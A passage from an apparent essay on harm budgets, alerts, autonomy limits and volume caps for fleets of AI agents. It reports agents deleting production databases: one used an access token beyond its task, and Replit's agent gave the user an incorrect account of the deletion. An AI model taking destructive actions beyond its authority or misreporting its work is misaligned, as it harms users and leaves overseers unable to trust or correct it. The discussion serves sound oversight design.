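If a bad release made 5% of the fleet's actions time out, the burn rate would be 50 and the fastest alert would go off after about 17 minutes. By then, the agents would have caused about 6,000 nuisances, which is tolerable if the timed-out actions are look-ups that succeed on the second try.

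### When one failure exceeds a month's budget

The same alerts are useless for serious irreversible harm. A budget of ten harms a year allows 0.82 in 30 days, and 2% of that is about a sixtieth of one harm. No alert can go off before the first harm, which then sets off all four at once. That one harm uses 122% of the 30-day budget and produces a burn rate of 876 over the hour.

Google describes a milder version of this problem. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives ten requests an hour, one failure produces a burn rate of 100 over that hour and uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget. Google suggests adding artificial requests, monitoring related services together, or having software retry failed requests. If each request is valuable and nobody will retry it, a company may want to investigate every failure, but Google concedes that the alert then comes "too late".

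Waiting for a pattern of harms is no better. Suppose the company acted only after three serious harms in 30 days. If harms were independent, a fleet exactly at the ceiling would reach three in about 5% of 30-day periods. A fleet causing harm at twice that rate would reach three in only 23% of them, so the company would usually miss the increase.

The company should therefore respond to every serious harm. Ten a year is few enough to investigate each one fully. Searching the logs for similar cases is urgent, because agents that share a model and instructions may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

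### Near misses and random audits

Blocked mistakes happen more often than harms, so they can reveal a change sooner. In the earlier example, the agents propose 292 serious mistakes a year. If the checks let 10 through, they block 282, or about 23 every 30 days. Suppose the company investigates whenever it confirms 34 or more blocked mistakes in 30 days. With no change in the agents' mistake rate, it would reach that threshold by chance about 2% of the time, but if the agents started making twice as many mistakes, it would notice within 30 days about 97% of the time.

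A raw count of blocked actions overstates how many mistakes the checks prevented, because it includes about 9,600 false alarms in 30 days. Someone has to confirm which blocks prevented a real mistake. At a minute each, the false alarms alone take about 160 hours to review.

The count of near misses is also misleading if the checks get worse. If their catch rate fell from 96.6% to 90%, they would block 263 mistakes a year instead of 282. That could look like a small improvement, but serious harms would rise from 10 a year to 29. The company should therefore keep planting known mistakes after launch to measure the catch rate, and track it alongside near misses.

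Staff audit a random sample of completed tasks to find failures that the checks missed. If they read 1,000 tasks a week and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of tasks contain an error that an auditor would spot. At 500,000 tasks a day, that could still mean up to 1,500 faulty tasks daily. Audits are useful for tracking repairable errors, but they will almost never find a serious harm.

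### Do near misses predict disasters?

In 1931, the American safety specialist Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. This ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, suggested that a company could prevent major injuries by reducing minor incidents. Safety managers have argued about this ever since.

The ratio is weak evidence. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care, notes that people call it a law although it was only an estimate. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accidents. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes his revised pyramid, which has 600 unsafe acts at its base for each major injury. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* reports that some critics blame accidents on poor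 management systems rather than on individual workers' actions, while other researchers have found statistical support for the theory.

Even a stable ratio wouldn't show that preventing minor incidents prevents major ones, because that depends on whether they have the same causes. An agent that tries to email a bank statement to the wrong customer has made the same mistake whether or not a check stops the email. A look-up that times out has little to do with that mistake, so the company could eliminate every time-out without preventing any leaks.

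The invented fleet has about 28 blocked mistakes for each serious harm, but only because its checks catch 96.6% of mistakes. A better check would immediately raise that ratio. The company should therefore compare near misses with harms of the same kind, but not expect a fixed ratio between them.

### An agent deletes a production database

An accident in February 2026 shows how differently these measures behave. It destroyed DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The platform's owner, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

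At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev began using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one.

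Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across. The agent loaded it without his noticing, so the list of resources Terraform managed now included the live course platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't intervene. By about 11 p.m., the database and all the backups he could see were gone. Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

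Amazon found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

A budget for failed commands would not have counted the deletion, because Terraform carried out the agent's instructions. An uptime budget would have registered the resulting outage at about 11 p.m. A total outage uses up a 99.9% budget 1,000 times faster than allowed, so Google's one-hour alert would have gone off in under a minute, but the data would already have been gone. The full day's outage was 33 times the 30-day allowance.

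Under the invented company's classes, the accident would have counted as serious irreversible harm at 11 p.m., when the only copy of important records seemed to have disappeared, and as a repairable error a day later. The company should put such an incident in the worst plausible class immediately and move it to a milder one only after somebody has tested the repair.

Only a record of near misses would have shown any sign of trouble before the deletion. Terraform unexpectedly listed new resources less than an hour earlier, and a rule suspending the agent's access after such a surprise would have prevented the loss. Grigorev later adopted a stricter rule. His agents can no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and tests every day that he can restore one.

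Other accidents have left even less time to react. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account of a single request that also removed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it far more authority than its task required. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the cloud provider, Railway, explains that the request was properly authenticated, so its system carried it out as it would have for any other program. Railway recovered the data and has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours.

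That delay is a better safeguard than any alert because it makes an irreversible action reversible. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a worse outcome from October 2026, in which hundreds of days of production work were reportedly lost.

### What to do when the budget runs out

A release freeze doesn't stop agents from failing at a steady rate, so the invented company has a different response for each class. The triggers below are also invented.

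| Class | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 300,000 in 30 days | Freeze releases except security fixes and urgent repairs. Roll back the latest release if failures rose with it |
| Repairable error | The 30-day budget runs out, or one cause uses a fifth of it | Do the same, and require staff approval for the kind of task responsible |
| Limited lasting harm | The 12-month budget runs out, or one cause uses a fifth of it | Withdraw the permission involved, so that agents prepare the action and staff carry it out |
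| Serious irreversible harm | Any single harm | Withdraw that permission from every agent until investigators have found and fixed the cause |
| Serious irreversible harm | Ten harms in 12 months | Stop all irreversible actions |

This works only if the permissions are narrow. If one leaked bank statement led the company to withdraw permission to send any email, staff would have to send 64,000 a day. If agents have a separate permission to email financial records, the company can withdraw only that one. It is also better to require approval for only a small number of unusual tasks, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands after a run of routine ones.

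The company could afford to shut down the whole fleet, although at $0.50 a task it would forgo $250,000 of savings a day. Stopping only irreversible actions would affect at most 80,000 tasks a day and forgo at most $40,000. The company should practise stopping agents, because customers waiting for refunds could suffer if agents stopped halfway through. Telukunta and colleagues, who run large agent platforms, report that rollback and emergency overrides stayed useful only when staff rehearsed them.

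The company also needs to act before the budget runs out. Tipton and Bramley (2018), two Google engineers, describe a policy with several thresholds, the first of which only notifies engineers that a target is at risk. The invented company could hold an outside review after the fifth serious harm and forbid new permissions until the review was complete. Even a fleet that averages 6.2 serious harms a year, the margin recommended earlier, would reach ten by chance in about 10% of years.

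Some of Google's exemptions are unsuitable for severe harm. Thurgood lets a team continue to work on new features if a company-wide network fault or another team's service used up its error budget. That is fair to the developers, but a customer whose records leak is harmed just as much when the model's supplier is at fault, and the operator can still withdraw the agents' permission. Google also suggests loosening a missed target if customers are satisfied, but ten victims among 15.2 million customers would hardly affect a satisfaction survey.

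### Should the budget refill?

Most error budgets cover a rolling period and refill as old failures drop out of it. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* gives the example of a 99.95% target over the previous 28 days, which allows 20.16 minutes of failure. It says the time limit enforces "a recency bias", which makes sense for slow pages because last month's delays no longer affect anyone.

Some of the budget for permanent harm has to return with time, because the ceiling is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable each year. A fleet with a lifetime allowance of ten harms would probably use it up in a year or two, and the company would then have to close a service that might cause less harm than human staff. One argument against refilling the budget is that the harm continues, since someone whose private records leaked last month is still suffering the consequences.

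A monthly refill is still a bad idea because the monthly share is 0.82 of a harm, and rounding it up to one would permit 12 a year. With a calendar-year budget, the fleet could harm ten people in December and ten more in January without exceeding either year's limit. A rolling 12-month period prevents this.

If the company withdrew one of the agents' permissions, such as emailing financial records, it should restore it when there is evidence that the repair works, rather than automatically when the allowance returns. A second harm from a supposedly fixed cause should also count as a breach, even if only two people have been harmed that year. If all ten harms came close together, the company might have to keep irreversible actions switched off for most of a year. If its managers want to restart sooner, somebody outside the business unit should have to approve a higher ceiling openly.

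### Letting the budget set the agents' autonomy

The CASE framework, published in August 2026, would adjust the agents' freedom continuously. Telukunta and colleagues write the rule as

*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B*(*t*))

where *a* is the agents' autonomy at time *t*, *B* is the remaining error budget, and *g* is any function that never falls as *B* rises. Agents get more freedom while the budget is healthy and more human review as it runs down. Once it is gone, nobody may expand their autonomy further. The invented company might let agents issue refunds of up to $500 while more than half the budget remains, but only $100 once less than a quarter is left.

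This is sensible for common failures, because the remaining budget measures recent performance well. For rare harms, the remaining budget mostly reflects luck. A fleet that causes 20 serious harms a year, twice the ceiling, still has a 19% chance of causing none in a given month. If the company widened autonomy after each clean month, it would often give more autonomy to a fleet that was getting worse. Undetected failures have the same effect, since they leave the budget looking full. Cutting autonomy also sends more work to human reviewers just when the agents are making more mistakes.

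The evidence for CASE doesn't include a test of this mechanism. Telukunta and colleagues coded 62 public incidents and found that 82% involved failures at more than one level, such as an agent's own controls and the human supervision around it. They also compared 22 software tools and scored 35 companies' deployments from public documents. All 35 scored at the lowest of five maturity levels, while adjusting autonomy by a live budget belongs to the highest. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms they describe, but they report no comparison of harm with and without variable autonomy.

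Until someone makes that comparison, it would be safer to use the rule only to restrict agents when the budget shrinks. Before giving agents more freedom, the company should require a healthy budget, a recent test of the checks, and evidence about the new actions it plans to allow.

### When a model changes

When a company deploys a new model version, much of the evidence that its agents are safe no longer applies, but past harms should still count against the harm budget. Otherwise the company could restore its full budget by installing an update. If the budget is ten people harmed per year and the old version harmed seven in the past year, the new version starts with three left.

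Old logs can still be useful, depending on the change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what they show about a modified agent before anyone deploys it. If the modified agent would have taken the same actions in a recorded run, the log already shows the outcome. If a stricter check would have stopped the run, the company needs to know whether the harm came before or after that point. If the agent would have carried on differently, the log can't show what it would have done.

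It is easy to leave the timing of harm out of a log. Suppose a log shows that an agent leaked a record during a 20-action task, but not when, and that a proposed check would have stopped the task at action 12. The check would have prevented a leak at action 15 but not one at action 5. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of omitting the timing, using 300 runs by agents in a simulated computer environment. They could certify that a stricter check would keep harmful runs to at most 6.4% when the timing was recorded, but only to at most 15.9% when it was not.

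The replacement model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, although the old model reproduced all of them from the same inputs and random seeds. The company therefore could not use the old logs to determine how safe the new model was, and would need new runs or very cautious bounds.

New runs can sometimes start partway through, from a saved copy of the environment. In another experiment, a modified check refused risky actions but let the agent try something else. Based on the logs alone, the share of harmful runs could be anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5%. Restarting the blocked runs from saved copies gave an estimate of 27.9%, close to the 28.8% observed in live runs. These rates are far higher than the invented fleet's target, so the experiment supports using this method to compare changes but can't show that a fleet stays within 3.4 harms per 10 million irreversible actions.

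The company should log every action in order, each check's score and decision, the time of any harm, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. It should also save enough of the environment to restart a task. Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where it can and regularly rerun a standard set of tests.

The operator can also release an update to 1% of the agents first. These agents take 100,000 actions a day, which is enough to detect a doubling of nuisances within a day. They would propose only about three serious mistakes a year, so a trial with no serious mistakes provides little evidence about the risk of severe harm. The smaller release still limits the damage, because a fault that stayed hidden for 60 days would affect 48,000 irreversible actions instead of 4.8 million.

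### Failures that never reach the budget

Every method so far depends on somebody noticing a failure and recording it correctly. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and gave the user an incorrect account of the deletion. The user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged that account.

Google recommends comparing budget use with customers' complaints and with faults that staff find by hand. In its example, most days with many support tickets also use a lot of the budget. But on one day customers raised 40 tickets and the service used no budget, and on another it used 10% of the budget with only five tickets. Both days deserve investigation, and the first might mean that monitoring is missing a whole type of failure.

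Two separate sources can also give a rough estimate of how many failures nobody has found. Suppose complaints reveal 40 misdirected refunds in a month and a search of bank records reveals 30, with 12 on both lists. The search found 12 of the 40 refunds that customers complained about, or 30%. If it found the same share of all misdirected refunds, there were about

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different refunds, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a refund that customers overlook may also be hard to find in the records.

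If a company counts each failure against its error budget on the day it happened, a failure that stays hidden for 60 days will have dropped out of a 28-day budget by the time somebody finds it, so it will never trigger a response. The company should record the original date but count the failure against the budget on the day of discovery.

Staff may also have reasons to record a failure as less serious than it was. A team close to its limit can value a loss at $990 instead of $1,010, decide that the customer approved the action, or call a leak a near miss because the recipient promised to delete the email. Thurgood anticipates some of this by requiring a team to work on reliability even if it stayed within its budget, when it did so only by miscategorising errors. He also states that the policy isn't meant as a punishment, which gives people less reason to hide failures.

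At the invented company, someone outside the team should classify every possible serious harm and recheck a sample of the milder ones. An unusual number of losses just under $1,000 would be a warning sign. The company should not set teams a target for near misses, because the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop reporting them.

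## Whether total harm should limit volume

A fleet that meets its target rate today will exceed its harm ceiling if it keeps growing and its agents don't improve. The operator can then make the agents safer, raise the ceiling or adopt a volume cap, which limits the number of actions, agents or users. Simple arithmetic doesn't support the intuitive idea that ten million risky actions need a limit when ten don't.

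### Why volume alone is no reason for a cap

Suppose that each action brings a benefit *b* and has probability *p* of causing a harm that costs *s*. If benefits and harms simply add up, then *N* actions are worth

net benefit = *N* × (*b* − *p* × *s*)

An action is worth taking a billion times if *b* is greater than *p* × *s*, and not worth taking even once if *b* is smaller. In the invented company, each task saves $0.50, and at the target rate the expected cost of serious harm is about a tenth of a cent per task. A billion tasks would save $500 million and seriously harm about 55 people, at a cost of $1.1 million. The ratio of benefit to harm would be the same for the first thousand tasks.

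A fixed ceiling conflicts with this argument. If the ceiling is ten serious harms a year, the tenth is tolerable and the eleventh is not, although the eleventh victim loses no more than the tenth. Anyone who wants a ceiling therefore has to show that the formula leaves something out.

### What the formula leaves out

Harm can grow faster than volume. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level, so a little extra pollution at that point does much more damage than the same amount earlier. Agents might have a similar effect if they interfere with each other. A fleet of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, and a fleet of 20,000 contains about 200 million. If each pair were equally likely to make conflicting changes to a record, doubling the fleet would quadruple the conflicts. When total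 harm is *psN* + *kN*², where *k* measures this extra effect, the best volume is

*N* = (*b* − *ps*) ÷ 2*k*

Agents that look after separate customers rarely interfere with each other, so *k* may be close to zero for the invented fleet.

A shortage of people to repair mistakes is more likely to matter. Suppose staff can correct 1,000 tasks a day, and 0.15% of the fleet's 500,000 daily tasks, or 750, need correction. If errors arrive at random and repair times vary randomly, the average time from error to repair is, by a standard queueing formula, 1 ÷ (1,000 − 750) of a day, or about six minutes. With 20% more volume, it rises to about 14 minutes. With 40% more, 1,050 errors arrive each day and the backlog grows by 50 a day. Some errors then become permanent because staff reach them too late. This justifies capping volume at what staff can handle until the company hires more of them.

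Faults that strike every agent at once are a weaker reason to cap volume than they seem. If such a fault appears once in ten years and harms people in proportion to the size of the fleet, doubling the fleet doubles the harm from each fault but doesn't make faults more frequent. Expected harm still grows only in proportion to volume. A cap is useful here if one disaster with 50,000 victims is worse than 50,000 separate accidents with one victim each, for instance because the disaster would bankrupt the company before it could compensate anyone.

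Uncertainty about *p* doesn't justify a permanent cap either, because expected harm depends only on the average of the possible values. But it can justify a temporary one, since a company learns about *p* by using its agents. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a new kind of irreversible action causes serious harm once in 10 million times, and a 5% chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to once in 1,000. The expected cost of harm is then about $1 per action, twice the $0.50 each action saves, so launching at full volume isn't worthwhile. A trial of 10,000 actions has an expected net cost of only about $5,000. If the fault exists, the trial will almost certainly reveal it, because the fault would cause ten harms on average. If the trial is clean, the company can expand with confidence, so starting small makes the deployment worthwhile.

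The formula also adds one person's gain to another's loss, so a positive total may not justify the harm to victims who don't share the benefit. But this objection applies to a single action as much as to a billion, and compensation or consent addresses it better than a cap does. When neither is possible, as when a stranger reads someone's medical history, a cap still limits the number of victims.

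### The case against caps

A cap on total harm increases harm if it sends work back to people who make more mistakes. On the earlier assumption, the invented company's former staff caused one serious harm in every 2 million tasks. If all of those harms came from irreversible actions, the staff caused about 3.1 per million such actions. Suppose testing shows only that the agents cause fewer than 1 per million. Under a ceiling of 10 harms a year, the agents could take 10 million of the 29.2 million irreversible actions, and staff would take the rest. The agents would cause at most 10 harms and the staff about 60. Without the cap, the agents would take all the actions and cause at most 29 harms.

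Caps also penalise large operators. Under a cap of 10 people harmed, a company with a tenth of the fleet's volume is allowed to fail ten times as often per action. If ten such companies each just met the cap, they would harm 100 people, while one large company doing the same work could harm only 10. A customer would be safer with the large company, but the cap might prevent it from serving her.

A company could get around a ceiling on total harm by splitting its fleet among ten subsidiaries and claiming a separate ceiling for each. Regulators can prevent the simplest version of this by treating companies with the same owner as one. The right rule is less clear when one supplier runs agents for 100 unrelated clients, because the ceiling could reasonably apply to the supplier or to each client.

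A cap can also delay the evidence that would justify lifting it, because agents produce evidence more slowly at low volume. Together these objections make a strong case against permanent caps based only on total harm. They are weaker against a cap tied to repair capacity, or one that rises automatically as agents prove reliable on work that nobody would otherwise do.

### Caps, fees and liability

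A regulator can put a price on volume instead of limiting it, either through a fee for each action or through liability, which makes the company pay for each harm after it happens. Weitzman's paper is the classic comparison of limits and prices, with pollution as one of its main examples. If the regulator knew exactly what each extra unit of volume was worth and how much harm it did, the choice wouldn't matter, because it could either order the best volume or set the fee at which the company would choose that volume.

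The two differ when the regulator misjudges what volume is worth to the company. A cap then holds volume at the planned level even if it is far more valuable than expected. A fee lets volume adjust, but it may settle well above what the regulator intended. Rewritten for the volume of agents' actions, Weitzman's main result is

advantage of a fee over a cap = *σ*² × (*c* − *d*) ÷ (2*c*²)

Here *σ* is the typical size of the regulator's error about the value of extra volume, *c* is how fast that value falls as volume grows, and *d* is how fast the harm from extra volume rises. The fee is better if *c* is larger than *d*, and the cap is better if *d* is larger.

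Suppose that each additional batch of 10,000 irreversible actions a day is worth $1,000 a day less than the previous one, and that the regulator's estimate of a batch's value is typically wrong by $2,000. If every batch does the same harm, *d* is zero, and the fee is better by an average of $2,000 a day. Weitzman writes that in this case "it would be foolish to name quantities," which here means setting a cap. If each batch does $3,000 a day more harm than the one before, because repair staff are falling behind, the cap is better by $4,000 a day.

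The regulator's uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula because it worsens a fee and a cap by the same amount. The exception is when volume is most valuable just when it is most harmful. After a storm, for example, an insurer's agents might have far more claims to process while mistakes hurt more and repair staff are busiest. A cap is then more attractive, since a fee would let volume surge when it does the most harm.

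Weitzman also finds that fees can go disastrously wrong more often than caps can. The danger is greatest when *c* is close to zero, as it may well be for agents. If every task saves $0.50 until the work runs out, companies will run every task when the fee is below $0.50 and none when it is above. But fees become more attractive as the number of independent companies grows, because those that gain most from extra volume can take more of it.

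For the invented company, the right fee would be only 0.7 cents per irreversible action at the target rate and $20,000 per harm. Even at one harm per million actions, it would be 2 cents, or $584,000 a year, which a company saving $91 million would pay without cutting its volume. That is the right outcome if $20,000 covers the harm. Someone who finds it unacceptable probably thinks that $20,000 is too low or ignores disasters.

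Unlike a fee, liability doesn't require anyone to know *p* in advance, and a company with worse agents automatically pays more. But liability fails when victims never discover the harm or the company can't afford to pay. If only half of all serious harms were discovered, the charge for each discovered harm would have to be $40,000 to have the same effect. Weitzman mentions a similar problem with open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check that the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, counting an agent's actions or confirming that a check is switched on is much easier than counting the emails that reached the wrong person unnoticed.

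A bill for driverless taxis in Washington, D.C., combined all these tools. Rogers (2026) explains in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that the November version would have allowed 200 vehicles per operator and 800 citywide. It would also have charged 7.5 cents a mile, treated the operator as the legal driver, and presumed the vehicle was in control if its driving system had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, that fee comes to about $112,000 per injury crash. But an operator with twice as many crashes would have paid the same per mile, so only the liability rules would have given operators a reason to drive more safely. The bill also dealt with drivers' jobs and funding for public transport, so the cap wasn't purely about safety. Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that a committee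 voted the bill down on 12 November.

### Lowering the accident rate as air traffic grows

In American aviation, officials worried about total harm without capping volume. In February 1997, a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore called on government and industry to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by a factor of five within ten years. It argued that if the rate stayed the same, growing traffic would bring more crashes, and cited a Boeing forecast that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week.

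The arithmetic is the same as for a harm ceiling. If traffic grows by 5% a year, it doubles in about 14 years, and the accident rate must halve over that time to keep the number of accidents constant. Cutting the rate fivefold over ten years would reduce accidents by two thirds despite that growth.

Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and chose the safety improvements likely to prevent the most deaths. It reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training were already on the way, so the team's work accounts for only part of the drop. The United States then went almost 16 years without a major airline crash, until a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

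Officials do limit flights when they lack the staff to handle them safely. In November 2025, during a government shutdown, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports because too few air traffic controllers were at work. It lifted the order within two weeks, once staffing recovered. Both policies make sense for agents. A company that expects to double its volume should plan to halve its failure rate, and it should restrict volume when the people who catch and repair mistakes can't keep up.

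### Knight Capital and limits on exposure

Some limits cap how much can go wrong before anyone reacts, without capping the yearly total. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges. Some brokers had let customers trade through their connections without checks, so a faulty program could place enormous orders in seconds. The rule requires automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake. A broker can still trade as much as it likes over a year if its exposure at any moment stays within the limits.

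The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the company's eight order-routing servers. Old code on the eighth began sending orders without recognising that they had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

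In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, and Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm, that year. A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million, partly because it had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The rule still applies, and Knight's failure is a better argument for enforcing such limits in software than for abandoning them.

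The invented fleet needs a similar limit. Its agents normally issue about 500 refunds an hour, which comes to $20,000 if the average refund is $40. A fault that turned every action into a refund would pay out almost $17 million an hour. Software that stopped refunds once they totaled $60,000 in any hour would allow for busy periods and prevent nearly all of this loss. Such a cap would have almost no effect in ordinary use, so even someone who accepts the additive argument should want it.

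### Small numbers for unproven cars

American law lets carmakers sell a limited number of vehicles that don't meet every federal safety standard. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the government may exempt a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as ordinary ones, but only if the maker sells no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in the United States in any 12 months. An exemption on these grounds lasts up to two years, and the maker must apply again to renew it. Since the maker must first present an analysis showing equal safety, the cap mainly limits the damage if that analysis is wrong.

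The law now matters for driverless taxis without steering wheels or pedals. On 30 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Zoox the first exemption for charging passengers in such vehicles. The exemption waives parts of eight standards, including those on mirrors, wipers and brake controls, until July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

The cap has had little effect on Zoox so far. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) puts its demonstration fleet at 105 vehicles, against a limit of 5,000 over two years. NHTSA's other conditions are probably more important. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA will adjust the conditions to the vehicles' behaviour and can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. NHTSA will also issue operating authorisations that may expand as the technology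 matures. For a fleet of agents, conditions that change with the evidence seem more useful than a fixed limit set by statute.

The cap also applies to the wrong risk. Driverless cars with ordinary controls need no exemption, so federal law lets a company deploy any number of them, even if their driving software is poor. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes NHTSA as treating whether a car brakes at the right moment as separate from its brake standard. The agency is now funding a three-year project to develop the first performance standards for automated driving. An operator of AI agents could make a similar mistake by capping the number of agents when the danger comes from a particular permission.

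Critics also worry that the policy favours whichever company gets in first. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) argues that Zoox will have an incumbent's advantage while the agency develops its standards. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit in steps from 25,000 to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. The limit could soon matter much less. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may be unnecessary once the agency has rewritten the standards that assume a human driver.

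### Halving Cruise's fleet

California used a cap on fleet size in response to accidents. On 10 August 2023, one state regulator allowed Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, another regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

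On 2 October, while the limit was in place, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024, and InsideEVs now describes Cruise as defunct.

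Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of accidents, but it doesn't make any car safer. Changing the fleet size would not have fixed software that pulled over with a person under the car. The cap allowed time for an investigation, which is a reasonable purpose for a cap. But the regulators had published no rule for how many incidents should trigger a cut or what evidence would let the fleet grow again, so moving from expansion to a 50% cut in eight days looks improvised.

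### A cap that rises with the evidence

A company can avoid improvising by choosing a formula before launch:

daily cap = harm ceiling ÷ (365 × upper bound on failure rate)

Suppose testing shows only that the hypothetical fleet causes fewer than 1 serious harm per million irreversible actions. If the ceiling is 10 serious harms a year, the fleet is allowed about 27,400 irreversible actions a day, or 34% of the planned 80,000. Staff take over the rest, and the fleet can continue its 9.92 million reversible actions a day.

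The rule of three requires 3 million actions without a serious harm to establish that bound. These actions have to come from realistic simulation, or from a period in which agents draft actions and people check them before carrying them out. They can't come from the capped fleet, because a company with no evidence would have a cap of zero.

After that, each month without a serious harm lowers the bound and raises the cap. The table shows a hypothetical fleet that updates its cap every 30 days and never causes a serious harm.

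| Day | Clean irreversible actions so far | Upper bound per 10 million | Daily cap | Share of planned volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | 10 | 27,400 | 34% |
| 30 | 3.8 million | 7.8 | 34,900 | 44% |
| 60 | 4.9 million | 6.2 | 44,500 | 56% |
| 90 | 6.2 million | 4.8 | 56,600 | 71% |
| 120 | 7.9 million | 3.8 | 72,200 | 90% |
| 150 | 10.1 million | 3.0 | 80,000 | 100% |

The fleet reaches full volume in five months. If the cap rose continuously, it would double every 76 days, because a larger fleet produces evidence faster.

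A serious harm lowers the cap. If one happened on day 60, the upper bound would rise to 4.74 divided by the number of actions, and the cap would fall from 44,500 to about 28,100. The fleet would then need about seven more months without a second harm to reach full volume. Agents exactly at the target rate would have only a 9% chance of completing the schedule in the table without a setback.

Checking the record every month doesn't weaken the 95% confidence before the first harm. Whatever the true rate of harm, there is only a 5% chance that the agents take enough actions without harm to push the cap above the safe level. If the company keeps raising the cap after one harm, that chance rises to about 8%, and it grows with each further harm the company allows before it stops raising the cap.

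The company should also leave out recent actions whose effects it may not have discovered yet. If it counts only actions at least 60 days old, the cap takes about 111 days to double instead of 76. That delay is worth accepting because some of the silent failures described earlier stayed hidden for 60 days.

New model versions need their own allowance. The combined upper bounds have to satisfy

*x* × *u*(new) + (*N* − *x*) × *u*(old) ≤ harm ceiling ÷ 365

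where *x* is the new version's daily irreversible actions, *N* is the daily total, and *u* is each version's upper bound. If the old version has 15 million clean actions, its bound is 2 per 10 million. A new version with a bound of 1 per million could then take about 14,200 of the 80,000 daily actions, while the old version handled the rest. This is much better than restarting the whole fleet at 34% with every update.

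The schedule in the table costs the company at most $2.5 million in lost savings, less than 3% of what it saves in a year. A permanent cap at 27,400 actions would cost up to $9.6 million a year. If the true rate were 1 per million, the cap would cost $500,000 per serious harm prevented, the same as the staff-approval safeguard the company earlier rejected as too expensive. If the true rate were lower, each harm prevented would cost more.

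Even the temporary cap could be a mistake for work that people already do. If staff really cause 3.1 serious harms per million irreversible actions, they would harm about 15 people while covering for the agents in those five months, while the agents would harm at most five doing the same work. If a fair comparison confirmed that the agents were clearly safer, it would be better to raise the ceiling openly for that work and keep the cap for tasks that nobody would otherwise do.

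### Many operators, each within its budget

Suppose 50 companies run fleets like the invented one and each harms ten people a year. Each company is within its ceiling, but together they harm 500 people a year. Someone who is a customer of all 50 has a yearly risk of about 1 in 30,000, although each company can truthfully report a risk of 1 in 1.5 million from its own agents.

The additive argument applies here too. If each company's agents do far more good than harm, 500 harms are no reason to close any of them. But the companies may share a model, a payment network or a few specialists who recover stolen money, so a fault or backlog that each treats as its own problem could be common to all of them. If 50 companies each leaked one record in the same week, the leaks would look like isolated accidents unless somebody could see them together.

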